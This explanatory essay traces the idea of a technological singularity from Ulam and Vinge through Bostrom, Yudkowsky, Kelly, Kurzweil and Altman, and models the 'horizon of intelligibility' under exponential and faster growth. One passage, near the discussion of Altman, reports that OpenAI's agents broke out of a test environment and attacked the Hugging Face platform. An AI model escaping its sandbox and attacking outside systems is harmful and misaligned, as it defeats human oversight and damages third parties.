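# Accelerating change and how far ahead the future can be understood

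## What does it mean to say that the future is unintelligible?

An unintelligible future is one that people living today could not understand. Many writers on technology expect such a future. They observe that technical change has sped up over the past few centuries, and they conclude that at some point people will no longer be able to understand it, either because the changes will come too fast or because minds greater than human ones will be making them. Writers usually call that point "the singularity", a word from mathematics, but they define it differently, and some of the definitions have little to do with understanding.

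### Von Neumann and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born co-founder of game theory and modern computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in how people live, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gives the idea one sentence, does not date the conversation, and hedges by writing that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching such a point.

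"Essential singularity" is a technical term, and both men knew its meaning. A singularity of a function is a point where the function stops behaving smoothly. Some singularities are simple, such as that of 1/z, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero, and near such a point the values come arbitrarily close to every number, however small a neighbourhood one looks at. Following the function towards the point therefore gives no idea of what to expect there. A page later Ulam remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", the method mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where it was first defined. That method fails at an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but they fit together well.

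Ulam's sentence is not about superior minds or, strictly speaking, about understanding. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the idea, quotes the sentence in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and comments that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Von Neumann's own essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) supports that reading. It describes an "accelerating industrial revolution" that had always had more territory and larger political units to expand into, and was now running out of both. Von Neumann adds that, in past experience, even smaller technological changes than those then in prospect had transformed political and social relationships. He also proposed to speculate about the technology of the next quarter-century, which suggests he did not think the future was unintelligible.

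Vinge's argument depends on superhuman intelligence. Without it, he writes, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". With it, they would face something worse, "an opaque wall across the future", which he thought science-fiction writers had felt first. Those writers could once set their wildest inventions millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. His reason for the wall is that lesser minds cannot follow greater ones, which does not depend on the speed of change.

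The founding texts already contain several different worries: that familiar life might end, that wealth might arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, and that people might be unable to foresee what is coming.

### Foresight, comprehension and keeping pace

To sort these out it helps to ask what a person who fails to understand the future is failing to do.

One possible meaning is a failure of foresight, where nobody can say in advance what a later world will contain. For example, nobody can predict the score of a football match with much confidence, but anyone who knows the rules can understand the result once the match is over.

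Comprehension, by contrast, is the ability to understand a later world once someone has explained it. Parents can tell a five-year-old that they will sign a mortgage on Friday. The child then knows what will happen and may report it accurately to a grandparent, but no amount of explanation will make the child understand what a mortgage is.

The remaining ability is keeping pace, or understanding changes as fast as they happen. A student who loses the thread of a fast lecture within ten minutes may be able to work through the same material from notes over a weekend. She can understand the material, but not at the speed of the lecture. Vinge's unabsorbed glut of riches looks like a failure to keep pace, whereas the wall he says science-fiction writers face appears to be a failure of foresight.

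Much of the best early thinking about these differences came out of a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people with high hopes of technology. One of the thirteen, the physicist Michael Nielsen, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He argued that a prediction doesn't have to be certain, and that a forecaster makes one as soon as she gives unequal probabilities to different outcomes. Any informed observer could do this before the American presidential election of 1996, when the evidence strongly favoured Clinton over Dole.

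By that standard, some foresight reaches very far. Nielsen's first example was Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, which makes it very likely that no later civilisation, however clever, will send signals faster than light. His second was the 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so they learned something new about all future machines just by thinking harder about what they already knew. Nielsen was much less confident about foresight into social, political and economic institutions, which forecasters predict badly even in a familiar society. He also noted that understanding something does not imply being able to predict it.

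Physics offers an example of this. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes that James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1873 of "singular points" such as a balanced rock. Anybody can understand why a balanced rock falls, but when it falls and in which direction may depend on a disturbance too small to measure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of Hanson's commentators, described the reverse case. If people now knew that their successors would rearrange the universe to produce as much pleasure as possible, they would have predicted the most important fact about that world but would still have no intuitive grasp of what living in it was like. Bostrom conceded that later beings might be as far beyond present humans in this respect as humans are beyond goldfish. He denied that this would stop humans from usefully predicting much of what those beings did.

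So the failure of one ability does not generally bring the failure of another. The apparent exception is that a person who could not grasp a future world after any amount of explanation could not grasp it as it arrived either. This is true of a single person whose mind stays the same, and of a population over five days, because the same people are alive at both ends. It is not true over fifty years, because most people in the later world will have grown up on the way to it, with schooling to match. Their great-grandparents' inability to understand that world would be no evidence that they themselves had lost track.

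### Several claims under one word

Bostrom complained in the same debate that "singularity" covered at least three distinct ideas, which he named Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that a graph of it would look almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far greater than human ones will exist. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines such a mind as one that drastically outperforms the best present-day humans in every way, including wisdom and social skill. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like after the singularity.

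Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and Unpredictability failed, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one but Vinge had been mistaken about its nature. He thought this question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

The claims need not be true together. Bostrom imagined a world with nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but he thought the transformation would still take several years because complex machines are so difficult to design. Vinge treated Verticality as a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Hanson (1998) quotes this reply with some impatience in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, because he wanted an analysis of the timing and Vinge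 had offered mainly an analogy with past progress.

Bostrom most disliked the claim of unpredictability, which holds that people cannot know anything about the world after the transition, not just that they know little. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not foresee how any present action would affect what came after. Bostrom also pointed out that "we can't know anything" about superintelligence is a philosophical thesis that its defenders need to argue for. He offered two counterexamples: a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light, and several competing superintelligences would probably obey some of the ordinary rules of economics.

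These examples refute a claim of total ignorance, but they are very coarse. Someone who knows only that something is expanding outwards from Earth knows almost nothing about what is happening on Earth. Vinge's position at the end of the debate was also more modest than the one Bostrom had attacked. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced it to two points: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. That comparison leaves room for a great deal of partial understanding.

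Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who had also taken part in Hanson's debate, grouped the views differently. His post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

- **Accelerating Change.** The core claim is that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up, while human intuition expects the future to bring about as much change as the past did. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so that forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.
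- **Event Horizon.** The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and produce a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so that the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. This is Vinge's school.
- **Intelligence Explosion.** The core claim is that smarter minds can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process surges up to superintelligence at the speed of electronics. Yudkowsky places himself here, with the statistician I. J. Good.

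Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, through the arrival of smarter-than-human machines and on to the year 2099. Her forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that this period is unpredictable. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress would outpace the old curve once faster minds were driving it. These two claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, since someone who says that the future is absolutely unpredictable can hardly also predict a rapid ascent to the limits of physics.

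The disagreement is easier to follow in terms of the three abilities. The strong form of Accelerating Change claims excellent foresight. Its adherents may well expect ordinary people to fall behind, but they cannot also hold that exponential growth makes the future impossible to foresee. The strong Event Horizon claim denies foresight and does not address the pace of change, which is the subject of the Intelligence Explosion. Someone who combines the dates from Kurzweil's school, the limit on foresight from Vinge's and the speed from Good's has a frightening but inconsistent picture of the future.

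Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", overlooking Ulam, whom Vinge had quoted. Confusion over its meaning has since made the term less useful. Sandberg (2009) reviews the definitions and models then in circulation and lists a "prediction horizon" as one of several senses. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, reports that AI alignment researchers no longer use "singularity" much.

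### The horizon and its two timescales

Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, proposed a better word for the limit of understanding, "the horizon", and wanted to keep "singularity" for the explosion in computing power. He was responding to Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to the Extropians list, who had followed Vinge in defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom objected that this definition made the singularity "observer-moment relative". If he found a meaningful prediction to make about the far future, no singularity would occur for him, even if computing power were exploding around him.

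Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology and another of the thirteen commentators of 1998, had nearly the same idea, which he called the "Concept Horizon". He preferred this phrase to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, can lie in many places at once and moves as one approaches it. He thought most people had already reached theirs, because they had no working model of their society and found it about as confusing as they would find any later one.

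The horizon of intelligibility, or simply the horizon, is the time between a given date and the first later date at which the world would be unintelligible to people from the earlier one. If people in 2000 could have understood every world up to 2030 and no further, their horizon was thirty years. Its length depends on which people one asks about, as Chislenko saw, and on what kind of understanding one requires. The horizon for foresight will usually be much shorter than the horizon for comprehension, because people can understand an explanation of a new thing more easily than they can predict it.

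An "unintelligible future" can mean two different things. In one, the horizon is decades away. People now could not understand the world of, say, 2070, but those who live through the intervening years understand each change as it comes, and by 2070 their horizon has moved to a later date. The limit still matters to anyone who makes commitments that extend beyond it, such as a pension fund. Michael Lorrey took this view on the Extropians list in 1998, writing that the singularity is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it. Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, answered by tying the word "singularity" to a definite event.

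In the other situation, the horizon is only days long. People on a Monday could not understand the world of the following Friday, and by Friday they would have failed to keep pace with the world they live in. Vinge had this situation in mind when he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine awoke. He could answer only by analogy with the rise of humankind.

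Both situations can occur in the same account. Vinge said that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. On his account, an observer in 1993 had a horizon of between 12 and 37 years, and an observer on the day before the event would have a horizon of one day. A limit at a fixed date gets one year closer every year, while Lorrey's horizon always stays the same distance away. A writer who says that the future becomes unintelligible in about thirty years could mean either. If the limit is a fixed date, people alive in the thirtieth year will no longer be able to understand what lies ahead, but if it moves as Lorrey's does, they will still be able to understand about thirty years ahead.

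Hanson thought that timing was the essential difference between Vinge's claim and what most people would accept anyway. Hardly anyone doubts that humanity's descendants could become very hard to imagine given a billion years, but Vinge proposed a few years. More recently, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has argued that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. This tenfold acceleration would shrink a thirty-year horizon to three years. Shrinking it to three days would require progress more than three thousand times faster than normal.

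### Exponential growth and doubling time

Most arguments about the horizon begin from exponential growth, which is growth by a fixed percentage per unit of time. The quantity gains more each year as it gets larger, but its doubling time stays constant.

Chislenko once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A child 1.2 metres tall would reach 2.4 metres after five years and 4.8 metres, about the height of a giraffe, after ten. This is a constant growth rate of about 15 per cent a year, but it adds 18 centimetres in the first year and more than 60 in the tenth. For modest rates, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the doubling time in years, so an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35. Chislenko told the story as a warning. Children stop growing, and he said that a projection that ignores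 the mechanism behind a trend is a mental exercise, not a law.

Whether a curve of this kind can contain a special point at which understanding fails depends on its shape. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has denied that it can. How long a given amount of growth takes depends on the doubling time, which varies enormously with what one measures. Bostrom put the doubling time of scientific knowledge since the Second World War at 10 to 20 years and that of computer processor speed at about 18 months. At those rates, over thirty years knowledge would grow by a factor of about three to eight and processor speed by a factor of about a million.

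## Does exponential growth have a point where the future becomes unintelligible?

An exponential curve has no built-in point where the future becomes unintelligible. Choosing one requires some other fact, such as the number of people on Earth or the capacity of the human brain. Kevin Kelly and Ray Kurzweil argued about this in 2006 and ended up agreeing about the mathematics, but they still drew opposite conclusions from it.

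### Why no date on the curve is special

Suppose that a quantity grows according to x(t) = A·exp(gt). Here t is the time in years, A is the size of the quantity in year zero, g is the growth rate, and exp(gt) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power gt. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69 / g. After a further s years the quantity is

x(t + s) = A·exp(g(t + s)) = exp(gs) · x(t)

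The multiplier exp(gs) depends on how long one waits, not on when the wait begins. Something that doubles every 15 years quadruples in 30, whether those 30 years start in 1700 or 2000. Moving along the curve is therefore the same as multiplying the whole curve by a constant, and relabeling the vertical axis to match restores the original picture exactly.

People who look at such a picture still tend to see a bend, where a long flat stretch gives way to a steep climb. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* describes growth as turning explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". But the position of the knee depends on how the chart is drawn. One reasonable definition puts it where the curve rises at 45 degrees on the page. For a continuous growth rate g, on a square chart that covers W years and is just tall enough for the final value, this happens ln(gW)/g years before the right-hand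 edge. With a doubling time of 15 years and a chart covering 150 years, that is 42 years. The knee is therefore in 1858 if the chart ends in 1900, and in 1958 if a chart of the same quantity ends in 2000. On a 300-year chart of the same data, the knee moves to 57 years before the edge. Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense* made the general point, before Kelly did, that no part of an exponential curve differs much from any other.

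Scale-invariance is a convenient name for this property, but strictly, it applies to power laws, such as the relationship between a square's area and the length of its side. Doubling the side multiplies the area by four, whether the square is a postage stamp or a field, so the relationship has no natural size. An exponential does have a natural size, its doubling time. Stretching its time axis by a factor of two changes its growth rate, but shifting it in time leaves its shape the same.

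Exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, however fast it is. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that a literal singularity, with an infinite rate of improvement, requires a quantity that grows faster than any exponential, so that its doubling time shrinks to zero. Hyperbolic growth does this, and it reaches infinity at a finite date.

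### Price and the living scientists

Derek J. de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, found exponential growth in science itself. In *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, he estimated that the number of scientific journals had grown by about 5 per cent a year since the seventeenth century. At that rate, the number doubled every 15 years, grew tenfold every 50 and had multiplied by about 100,000 since roughly 1700.

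Derek de Solla Price opened *Little Science, Big Science* (1963, later reissued as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*) with the remark that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at that moment. With steady exponential growth, the proportion would have been about the same in 1900, in 1800 and even around 1700, when there were very few scientists. Suppose the number of people entering science doubles every 15 years and a scientist lives for 45 years after starting. Three doublings fit into those 45 years, so the scientists who started earlier, and have died, make up one eighth of everyone who has ever been a scientist. The remaining seven eighths, or 87.5 per cent, are alive, whatever the date.

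Price recognised that steady exponential growth could not explain why science had changed its character in his own century, since the growth rate was the same in every century. He also applied the statistic to a single lifetime. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*, he says that a young scientist who looks back at the end of a normal life will find that 80 to 90 per cent of all scientific work took place before his eyes. Every generation of scientists since the seventeenth century could truthfully have said the same, and could easily have concluded that it was living at the turning point.

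The statistic has held up. In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend counted doctorates from five countries, including the United States and China, assumed that people earn them at 27 and die at 80, and found that 90 per cent of all scientists were still alive. The exact figure is unreliable because his count leaves out anyone before 1900 and extrapolates backward for most countries before 1999. He also found that growth had slowed slightly, from a doubling every 15 years in Price's time to one about every 18 years since 1961.

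### A simple model of the horizon

The same algebra gives a length for the horizon of intelligibility. None of the writers discussed here proposed the following model, which is only a calculation to show how the horizon behaves under exponential growth. Suppose that the world becomes unintelligible to a group of people once capability, however one measures it, has grown K-fold since their time. The horizon H is then the time it takes capability to grow by that factor:

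exp(gH) = K, and so H = ln K / g

The horizon is again the same whatever the starting date. If K and g stay the same, people in 1800, 1900 and 2000 can all look the same number of years ahead before the world stops making sense to them.

Nobody knows what K is, or whether a single number could be enough. This section arbitrarily uses K = 30, which is about 4.9 doublings. If capability doubles every 15 years, the horizon is about 74 years. If it doubles every two years, the horizon is about 10 years. The table shows the horizon for several quantities, both at K = 30 and at a much larger K.

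| Quantity | Doubling time | Horizon if K = 30 | Horizon if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output growing by 2 per cent a year | 35 years | 172 years | 349 years |
| New doctorates per year | 18 years | 88 years | 179 years |
| Scientific journals | 15 years | 74 years | 149 years |
| Scientific papers published per year | 9 years | 44 years | 90 years |
| Anything that doubles every two years | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
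| Processor speed | 18 months | 7 years | 15 years |

The choice of K is arbitrary, but the horizon depends on its logarithm, so raising K from 30 to 1,000 only doubles the horizon. The choice of quantity matters much more. Different measures intended to track the growth of science give horizons between 44 and 88 years, and processor speed gives a horizon of seven years.

Processor speed also shows how the model can go wrong. Felten counts about 33 doublings in roughly fifty years of Moore's law, a ten-billionfold increase. With K = 30, the world would have become unintelligible more than six times in those fifty years, each time to people who had understood it only seven years earlier. That did not happen, so either processor speed is a poor measure of what people have to understand, or it has to rise by far more than thirtyfold before the world changes much.

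With steady growth at familiar rates, no plausible value of K gives a horizon of only days. If capability doubles every two years, a five-day horizon would require K to be about 1.005, meaning that a half a per cent rise in capability would put the world beyond understanding. If K stays at 30, a five-day horizon would require capability to double about once a day.

### The exchange between Kelly and Kurzweil

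The argument began when the blogger Kevin Drum wrote in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that he already agreed with most of Kurzweil's book, but that one of its charts was a cheat. The chart, headed "Countdown to Singularity", plotted the time between major events in the history of life and technology against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line. Major inventions came several thousand years apart ten thousand years ago, and a few decades apart a century ago.

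Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before Drum was writing, so Drum extended it to the previous month. On the extended line, major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum asked why the singularity was supposed to be forty years away when it should have been imminent.

Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on a log-log plot in this way is invalid. A valid projection needs a linear time axis and a logarithmic scale for the growing quantity, and the forecaster must also check that the trend will not level off.

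Kelly took up Drum's chart the following year, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, and drew a much larger conclusion from it: the singularity is a phantom that moves with the observer, always near and therefore meaningless. If Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same graph in 1800, he wrote, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The same would have been true at the invention of radio or the appearance of the first cities. Kelly thought that ordinary linear charts had the same defect, since an exponential looks almost vertical wherever the chart ends. He included drawings by Philip Winston in which the curve shoots upwards at the right-hand edge. When Winston extends the chart by ten years, the part that was steep looks flat, and a new steep part appears at the new edge. Kelly also argued separately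 that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it.

Winston's drawings are sound and show the moving knee again. The argument from Drum's chart needs more care, because Kelly wrongly says that exponential growth appears as a perfectly straight line on a log-log graph. Taking logarithms of x = A·exp(gt) gives ln x = ln A + gt, which is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic (a semi-log plot). A straight line on a log-log plot represents a power law.

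The straight line on Kurzweil's chart means that the gap between events is roughly a fixed fraction of T, the time before the present. On Drum's figures, that fraction is about a third. This gives gaps of some 3,000 years at 10,000 years ago, about ten days at one month ago, which is close to Drum's week, and twenty minutes between major inventions at one hour ago. The gaps shrink to nothing at T = 0, and because the chart measures time backwards from the present, its construction places the singularity at the present. If the gaps had been shrinking exponentially, they would have had some definite length at the present, and the line would have flattened out as it approached.

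Kelly is right that Franklin's chart would have looked much the same, but not for the reason he gives. An event 10,000 years before 2005 was 9,795 years before 1800, a difference too small to see on a logarithmic axis that runs back millions of years. A chart of this kind therefore cannot show whether the process is heading for 1800, 2005 or 2045. It is also weak evidence of acceleration, since a chronicler who remembers recent events in finer detail than remote ones will produce a similar line even if history was not accelerating.

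In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that exponential growth is smooth, that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He again rejected Drum's extension and said that the log-log charts were only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past. He explained that the word "singularity" was a metaphor based on the event horizon around a black hole, where nothing is infinite but seeing past the boundary is very hard. He thought people could still make meaningful statements about what lay beyond the singularity, as physicists can about the inside of a black hole.

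Kurzweil argued that a smooth exponential curve can still become "explosive" once it reaches a level that matters. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20, 40 and 80 million, and this growth changed the world. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot.

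### Relative and absolute thresholds

Kelly and Kurzweil can both be right about the curve because they use different thresholds. In the simple model above, the threshold is relative: the world becomes unintelligible to people once capability reaches K times the level of their own day. The threshold rises along with capability, which produces the receding horizon that Michael Lorrey described in 1998. This is close to Kelly's view, though "meaningless" is too strong because the limit still matters to a pension fund.

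Kurzweil's threshold is an absolute level of capability, L, that is the same for every observer. If capability x(t) grows exponentially at a rate g per year, it will reach L in ln(L / x(t)) / g years. Since ln x(t) grows by g every year, the time left falls by exactly one year per year.

Suppose capability was 1 in 2000 and doubles every two years. With a relative threshold of K = 30, people in 2000 can understand the future as far as 2010, people in 2005 as far as 2015, and people in 2010 as far as 2020. With an absolute threshold of L = 30, the limit is 2010 for everyone, so the two thresholds give the same limit only for people in 2000.

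With an absolute threshold, unlike a relative one, people who live just before the crossing could have a horizon of only days, even under perfectly steady growth. But capability rises by only about half a per cent in the last five days, so the threshold would have to be extremely sharp. Sharp thresholds do exist, as when water on a stove warms smoothly and then boils. When Kelly reissued his essay in early 2026, a reader objected that the singularity had never really been a question about rates, since in a phase transition the rules can change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. In a reply that appears to be his own, Kelly accepted this, admitted he had conflated the two ideas, and wrote that such a transition could come "any day now". This is a large concession, given his earlier claim that the singularity is "always near". His point about exponentials still holds, but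 it is much less reassuring.

Which kind of threshold fits human understanding is partly an empirical question. People seem to notice proportions more than amounts, which favours the relative kind. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Felten's post, gives the example of a clerk who needs a minute to make a ledger entry. An adding machine cuts that to a couple of seconds and a punched-card tabulator to a hundredth of a second, and both are enormous changes. But nobody would notice another hundred operations a second on a computer that already performs a billion. Price similarly suggested that, for growing scientific institutions, going from 10 doctorates a year to 20 is about as hard as going from 100 to 200.

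Kurzweil's best candidate for an absolute threshold is the human brain. He estimates that a working simulation of all its regions would take between 10^14 and 10^16 computations per second, and he uses the higher figure to be safe. Because the brain's capacity is fixed, a machine whose capacity keeps doubling every two years must eventually pass it. His date for the singularity, 2045, also depends on a fixed level of computation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the date as an extrapolation of hardware trends combined with a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt human society.

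Errors in the estimate of computing power required shift dates of this kind fairly little, but errors in the growth rate shift them a lot. The hundredfold gap between Kurzweil's low and high estimates is less than seven doublings, or about ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months. In Drum's summary of the book, a $1,000 computer needs a billionfold improvement to match a brain and gets there in about twenty years. That is thirty doublings, which assumes one every eight months. At one every 18 months, it would take 45 years.

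A larger difficulty is that people may not stop understanding the world when machines match the brain's capacity. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago without confusing anyone. To conclude that people cannot understand what happens after machines exceed the brain's capacity, Kurzweil needs a further premise about what greater minds would do and whether lesser ones could follow it. The Arpanet example has the same gap. It shows that consequences depend on absolute levels, but people watched the network grow and learned to use it as it changed the world in the 1990s.

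The threshold may also be imprecise. Tyler argues that there is no single human intelligence to overtake, since people vary widely and machines already far exceed them at some tasks while lagging at others. He also does not think that prediction fails at any one date. Small uncertainties grow at different speeds for different things, so some events are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable billions of years ahead. On this view, the future would become harder to predict gradually, over a long period, even if there were an absolute threshold.

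A threshold that looks absolute may move. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines, which would give them more capacity than the brains that set the original limit. Scientists have already found a way around a fixed limit on how much each of them can read. No scientist can read twice as many papers every 15 years, so if each had to follow all of science, everyone would have lost track generations ago. Price found that researchers instead cluster into groups of about a hundred, which he called invisible colleges, whose members mostly follow one another's work. This keeps the profession going even though each scientist understands a shrinking share of the whole.

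Fixed limits can also stop the growth. In *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Pendlebury reports that Price called the doubling of science every 10 to 15 years a "fundamental law" but knew it could not last. Science had grown 100,000-fold, and Price calculated that another hundredfold increase would give "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". At his rate of a tenfold increase every 50 years, that would take about a century. Like Kurzweil's threshold, this one is absolute, meaning that it is set by something outside the curve, but here growth has to slow before reaching it. Kenny adds that growth that is about to level off looks exponential until it is almost there. Kurzweil accepts that a forecaster has to rule this out for each trend, and he spends a good deal of his book trying to do so.

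### Altman's smooth curve

The best-known recent statement of the view that the curve has no break comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This correctly describes an exponential. If capability doubles every 15 years, it will be 32 times today's level in 75 years, and it was about 3 per cent of today's level 75 years ago. The ratio is the same in both directions, but on a graph scaled to today's level, the curve looks steep ahead and almost flat behind.

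He expects people to keep pace with change by adapting as they go. They are amazed when a machine writes a good paragraph, but soon they take that for granted and wonder when it will write a novel. He is much less confident about foresight, and finds it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, ten years after he was writing. The two claims fit together well if the threshold is relative, so that people can see perhaps a decade ahead from wherever they are.

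Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Altman went further in July 2026, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and adding, "This is the moment." He said this shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A smooth exponential has no point that stands out from the rest, so his claim has to rest on some particular event or level. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disputed that such a point had been reached. He argued that the singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and that the agents had been pursuing a task humans gave them. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that if the change is gradual, as Altman describes it, each new capability could count as another sign that it has arrived.

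Altman also writes that the rate of progress "will keep accelerating", and raises the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. If he means that the absolute gains get bigger each year, any exponential does that. But if the doubling time itself falls, as a decade of research in a month would suggest, the growth is no longer exponential, and the essay's picture of the curve does not cover it. The curve could still be smooth, but g would rise with time, and the horizon ln K / g would get shorter.

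## What kind of growth would shorten the horizon from decades to days?

With a relative threshold K, the horizon stays at ln K / g under steady exponential growth, so it can shrink only if the growth rate g rises. For K = 30, the value used below unless otherwise stated, growth would have to be about 5,400 times faster to cut the horizon from 74 years to five days.

If the growth rate changes over time, the horizon H is however long it takes the accumulated growth to reach ln K. Writing g(t) for the growth rate at time t and differentiating that condition gives the speed at which the horizon itself changes:

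dH/dt = g(t) / g(t + H) − 1

So how H changes depends on how today's growth rate compares with the rate at the far end of the horizon. If the two are equal, H stays the same. If growth at the far end is twice as fast as today's, H shrinks by half a year every year. If it is slower than today's, H lengthens.

This means that H cannot shrink by more than a year per year as long as capability never falls, because a world too advanced for people in 2036 to understand is also too advanced for people in 2026, who start from a lower level. If the horizon will be five days in 2036, it is at most ten years and five days in 2026. People in 2026 may believe it is 74 years because they expect growth to stay steady, and they may discover their mistake suddenly. But the horizon itself cannot drop from decades to days within a few years.

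### A growth rate that doubles every decade

Suppose that the growth rate r itself grows exponentially, at a rate of a per year. Over the next H years the logarithm of capability then rises by (r/a)(exp(aH) − 1). Setting this equal to ln K and solving for H gives

H = (1/a) · ln(1 + a · ln K / r)

As r rises, the horizon keeps getting shorter but never reaches zero, and capability never becomes infinite.

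Kurzweil (2005) makes a similar claim in *The Singularity Is Near*. He says the "paradigm-shift rate", the rate at which people replace their fundamental technical approaches, doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the rate of the year 2000, about a thousand times what the twentieth century achieved.

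If the rate starts at one year of progress per year in 2000 and doubles smoothly every ten years, the total for the century is (10 / ln 2)(2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches only at its end gives Kurzweil's figure. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to 20,460. The same shortcut reproduces two of his other numbers. He says that the twentieth century amounted to 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate and that a century's worth of progress will take 25 years, while smooth doubling gives 14 and 30. Both methods give the same thousandfold ratio between the centuries. The 40 per cent error matters far less than the assumption that the rate will go on doubling for a hundred years.

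In the same passage, Kurzweil expects twenty years of progress in the fourteen years from 2000 to 2014, and another twenty in the next seven. If each further block of progress took half as long as the one before, the blocks would take 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... = 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. A rate that doubles every decade never becomes infinite, and Kurzweil says elsewhere in the chapter that growth rates will stay finite, so he presumably did not mean the halving to continue.

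Whether this shortens the horizon depends on what a "year of progress" means. If it adds a fixed amount to capability, a rate of progress that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth with a ten-year doubling time, and the horizon settles at 49 years. If it raises capability by a fixed percentage, the growth rate itself doubles every decade and the horizon shrinks. Kurzweil calls this stronger pattern "double" exponential growth and believes it is common, giving the price-performance of computing as an example.

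Suppose capability was doubling every 15 years in 2000 and its growth rate doubles every decade. The horizon then falls from 26 years in 2000 to about two years in 2050 and 26 days in 2100, and reaches five days around 2124. If the doubling time in 2000 was 18 months instead, the horizon still doesn't reach five days until about 2091. So even under the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim, the horizon takes most of a century to shrink to days.

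### Growth that feeds on its own size

In Kurzweil's pattern the growth rate rises with the calendar. It can also rise with the quantity itself, as when more researchers make discoveries that support still more researchers. The simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = a · x^(1+e)

If e is zero, this is exponential growth. If e is positive, the growth rate is a·x^e, which increases as x does. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating from time zero gives

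1 / x(t)^e = 1 / x(0)^e − e · a · t

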